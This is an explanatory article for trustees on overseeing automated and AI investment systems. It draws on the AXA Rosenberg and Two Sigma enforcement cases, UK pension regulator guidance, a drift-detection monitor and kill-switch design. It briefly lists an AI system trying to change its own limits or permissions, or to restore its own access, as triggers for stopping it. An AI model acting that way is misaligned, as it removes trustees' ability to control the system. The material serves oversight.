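AXA Rosenberg was a money manager whose computer model made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part of the model valued companies, another estimated risk, and a third, the optimizer, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm introduced a new version of the risk part in April 2007. Two programmers wrote most of the code that connected it to the optimizer, and nobody independent checked their work.

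Some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert them. As a result, the optimizer gave little weight to risks that many companies share, such as belonging to the same industry. A similar mistake in the widow's trust might turn the 16% volatility of shares into 0.16%. An all-share portfolio would then appear to have almost no risk and fall well within the 11% limit. A checking program that used the trustees' own volatility figure would block that portfolio.

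The firm's simulations before the launch missed the error. An employee found it in June 2009 while comparing the risk model with a newer version. A senior official, whom the SEC (2011) later identified as the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it yet. The firm corrected the American portfolios in September and the rest by early November, but its chief executive did not learn of it until late November. Clients learned of it on April 15, 2010, after the SEC had announced an examination. A pension board that met quarterly would have held about a dozen meetings between the start of the error and that date.

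Consultants hired by the firm estimated that the error harmed 608 of the 1,421 portfolios and cost them $216.8 million. The firm repaid the money and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither the firm nor Rosenberg admitted or denied the SEC's findings. The SEC (2012) described these as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The firm also agreed to pay $65 million to settle a separate lawsuit led by four pension funds, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

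The clients complained that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility for the poor results. An industry cap, checked against the custodian's records by someone other than the firm, would have given the clients firmer grounds for their complaint. They could have insisted on a correction even though the cap would not have identified the faulty code.

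AXA Rosenberg also had a written policy requiring staff to tell senior management about any breakdown in controls that cost $25,000 or more. The policy relied on the people who knew about the error to report it, and the most senior of them had ordered the others to keep quiet. The settlement required the firm to let employees report problems anonymously to a compliance committee. Trustees could ask whether their manager has such a channel, and could include a term in the contract requiring the manager to tell them about any material error within a fixed number of days.

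### Two Sigma's open parameters

AXA Rosenberg introduced a faulty change itself, whereas one Two Sigma employee changed more than a dozen models without permission. Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*, which reproduces the SEC's announcement, reports that employees had recognized weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019. The firm did not address the weaknesses until August 2023, and the employee made these changes in the meantime.

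Besides agreeing to the $90 million in penalties, Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). The SEC later sued the employee for fraud, alleging that he secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 and earned millions of dollars in extra pay, as FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports. On that account, the alterations lasted about 21 months, rather than the nearly four years in the CFA Institute article, although the weakness that made them possible lasted more than four years.

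The two cases call for different controls. Independent testing might have caught the conversion error at AXA Rosenberg, but restricting who could edit the code would not have, since the programmers had permission to write it. Two Sigma needed to restrict who could change its models and to detect any change. The checking program can help detect changes by calculating a digital fingerprint of each approved file every day, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The fingerprints must cover the settings as well as the model itself.

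Fingerprints do not work for a language model that runs on a vendor's computers, so Aldridge and Krawciw recommend logging the vendor's model name and version with every output. These records help trustees trace a sudden change in behavior to an update, although trustees still have to trust the vendor to label its versions accurately.

### What The Pensions Regulator expects

Britain's Pensions Regulator published its AI plan on May 20, 2026. *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026) lists the regulator's initial expectations of trustees. They include "rigorous testing, assurance and ongoing monitoring of AI systems", regular review of the controls, and assurance that advisers and service providers have similarly robust arrangements.

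Detailed guidance followed on October 29. Many trustees already needed it, because 76% of the 61 British pension schemes in an Aon survey reported some use of AI by trustees, according to Tapper (2026), in *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*. Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026) explains that the guidance creates no new legal requirements. Its seven principles are:

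1. Start with a real problem and not with the technology.
2. Keep human responsibility central.
3. Treat governance as continuing work.
4. Plan for disruption, including the failure of an AI system.
5. Use good data.
6. Be transparent and able to explain decisions that AI informed.
7. Support fair and accessible outcomes for members.

Under the second principle, trustees should be able to answer six questions about each significant use of AI, including uses by their service providers. The guidance does not apply to family trusts, but the widow's trustees could use the same questions.

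| What trustees should be able to say | A possible answer for the widow's trust |
|---|---|
| What AI they use, and why | A licensed system that trades a short list of share and bond funds, to keep the portfolio close to its target mix |
| What it improves, and which decisions it may influence | Quicker rebalancing; it can influence the share weight, and so the widow's income and her children's growth |
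| What data it uses, and how they handle it | Prices, fund holdings and custodian records; no medical letters |
| Who is accountable, and how they test it | The trustees; an independent reviewer runs stored test orders before each new version trades |
| How a person can challenge and override it | It refers reserved decisions to the trustees, and any trustee can stop it |
| What happens if it fails | The custodian refuses its orders, and the trustees rebalance by hand |

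The guidance is less definite about investing. According to Mayer Brown, oversight should be proportionate to risk, and a system that is integral to trustees' decisions may need more oversight than a narrow administrative tool. A system that trades unattended presumably needs stricter oversight still. But the firm's summary includes no interval for reviews and no test for which model updates need approval.

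Under the guidance, trustees should also be able to explain why they accepted or rejected an output that significantly influenced a decision. If this applied to every trade, no system could trade unattended, because someone would have to accept or reject each order. It would be more sensible for trustees to record their reasons when they set the limits, approve a new version or grant a waiver. The regulator's October guidance on hidden exposure to the AI industry does not settle the point, because it covers what a portfolio holds, not how trustees use AI.

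A working group that the regulator convened published a practical guide for trustees on November 24, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026).

Other official guidance is aimed at financial firms. In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk that called for independent validation, ongoing monitoring and a comparison of forecasts with results. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that it assumes a model will behave consistently between reviews. This seems a little harsh, since the guidance asks for ongoing monitoring, but a bank that validated a model once a year and did little in between would be relying on that assumption. Aldridge and Krawciw also say that a 2025 report on AI from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, identifies gaps in governance but does not set out controls that a firm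 could build.

### Can trustees detect a change that nobody announced?

In May 2026, 88% of the finance professionals who answered an informal LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw said they had no working governance framework for AI agents. Their paper suggests that the true share is probably higher, because the self-selected respondents were unusually attentive to AI. But people who worry about weak governance may also have been more likely to answer, which would make the poll overstate the problem.

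The paper's count of official filings is better evidence. It covers 100 of the largest money managers and draws on Form ADV, the disclosure document that American investment advisers file with the SEC. Seventy-five managers disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those disclosed a formal governance policy. The other 51 may have policies they did not mention. These filings are public, so trustees can check their own manager's and ask about anything missing.

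The paper also proposes a monitor for "policy drift", meaning a change in how a system makes decisions. It demonstrates the monitor on invented data. In each of 500 periods, a trading cost varies at random and a system chooses the size of its position. At first, the system reduces its position by 0.2 for each one-unit rise in cost. From period 300, it reduces the position by 1.2 for the same rise. A hard limit of 1.5 on the size of the position applies throughout, so a program that checked only that limit would not detect the change.

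The monitor looks at how closely costs and positions move together. From this it estimates what the paper calls regret, which is the loss, by the system's own objective, from having to act on the average cost instead of the actual one. If the system's response to cost is a straight line, the formula is:

regret = −½ × covariance of cost and position

Before the change, the covariance is −0.2, so regret is 0.10. After the change, the covariance is −0.90, which would give a regret of 0.45. The actual regret is 0.53 because the hard limit cuts off the largest positions, which makes the response nonlinear.

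A passive version of the monitor, which needs only the record of costs and positions, took 55 periods to raise an alarm. A replay version, which repeats the system's past decisions with different costs and everything else unchanged, took seven because this removes much of the noise. If each period were a trading day, the replay version would have found the change in less than two weeks, while the passive version would have taken nearly the whole time between quarterly meetings.

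These results show that the method can work when its designers know what changed and when, which is harder to know in real markets. If the swings in trading costs doubled, regret would rise to about 0.40, above the replay version's alarm level of 0.25, even though the system had not changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove that somebody altered the system. Trustees should ask for a contractual right to rerun the vendor's decisions with changed inputs, which does not require the vendor to reveal how its model works. A small trust could have someone rerun the 20 test portfolios every month.

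The paper's crowding simulation deserves less weight, because Aldridge and Krawciw chose the model's settings to produce the rise in joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. They assumed that each of the two simulated agents loses money in 60% of calm periods and 85% of stressful ones. Two unrelated agents with those odds would both lose money in 36% of calm periods and 72% of stressful ones. The shared signal therefore adds only about three percentage points in calm periods and seven in stressful ones.

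### Committees that approve without checking

AXA Rosenberg told clients that its Investment Committee reviewed and approved changes to the model. The SEC found that the committee "rarely convened". On September 24, 2009, it authorized the change that corrected the error. Some members did not know that there was an error or that the change would fix it, so they could not judge what they were approving.

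At a board meeting that October, a director of the firm asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Asking him was not enough, because he had the most to hide. Trustees should put at least some of their questions to someone who did not build the system and does not earn more when it performs well.

This is one case, and it involved deliberate concealment, so it is not evidence of how often honest committees approve proposals without thinking. Nor is a high approval rate, because trustees who accept all 75 proposals in a quarter may be careless, or the proposals may be good. Trustees could find out which by having the reviewer plant four faulty proposals a year, with a block that keeps them from reaching the market. A trustee who normally notices half of such faults has about a 6% chance of missing all four.

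Recording reasons is a cheaper remedy. According to Mayer Brown, the British guidance expects trustees to be able to say what the AI relied on, what checks people made, who decided, and why they accepted or rejected the output. A language model can write a convincing paragraph on all of this in seconds, so the record should include something the trustee had to do. For example, a trustee might write, "I checked the 64% share weight against the custodian's statement and approved the sale because the widow needs $150,000 for care in March."

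Before approving a new version, the trustees or their reviewer should ask in writing what fault the change corrects, when the fault began and which portfolios it affected. Someone at AXA Rosenberg would then have had to either disclose the error or give a false written answer.

### Stopping the system and running without it

Trustees need to be able to stop a system without its supplier's help. The simplest way is to tell the custodian and the broker to refuse the system's orders and cancel any that are waiting. The system must not be able to restore its own access. Stopping it should leave the existing investments in place, since selling them is a separate decision.

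Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that automatic stops rely on signals inside the model and not on the confidence it states, which can be misleading. Trustees who license a system may have no access to those signals. They can still set triggers that anyone can check from outside:

- an order causes a breach that the checking program should have blocked
- the system's record of its holdings differs from the custodian's
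- the model's version changes without notice
- the system tries to change a limit or its own permissions.

Any one trustee should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require a second person and a written reason. This will cause some unnecessary stops, but they would do very little harm to the widow's trust. If bonds stayed flat and share prices moved by 16% in a quarter, which is about two standard deviations, the share weight would be 55.8% after a fall or 63.5% after a rise. Both are within the limits without any trading. If the system has met its cash target of $140,000, the trust can pay the widow for six months without relying on new dividends and interest.

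Switching off the software would have helped K1's investor much less, because $1.5 billion of futures would have remained in the account and somebody would still have had to decide within hours whether to sell them. Trustees should therefore let a system borrow or use derivatives only if they have a person on call who can manage those positions.

Leaving a system permanently takes more preparation. The vendor may close, raise its price or withdraw the version that the trustees tested. A contract that requires 120 days' notice of a withdrawal would give trustees who meet quarterly at least one meeting at which to choose a replacement. The trustees should keep their own copies of the limits, the trading logs and the records of what each holding cost. They need the cost records for tax and may need the logs years later to prove a claim against the vendor.

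Mayer Brown reports that the regulator wants pension schemes' continuity plans to cover AI that fails or becomes unavailable. Trustees can test such a plan once a year by stopping the system for a week and doing its work by hand. If the trust holds two index funds, they would check the share weight against the custodian's figures, place any rebalancing order and make the widow's payment. A sole trustee who could not do this should arrange in advance for a manager to take over.
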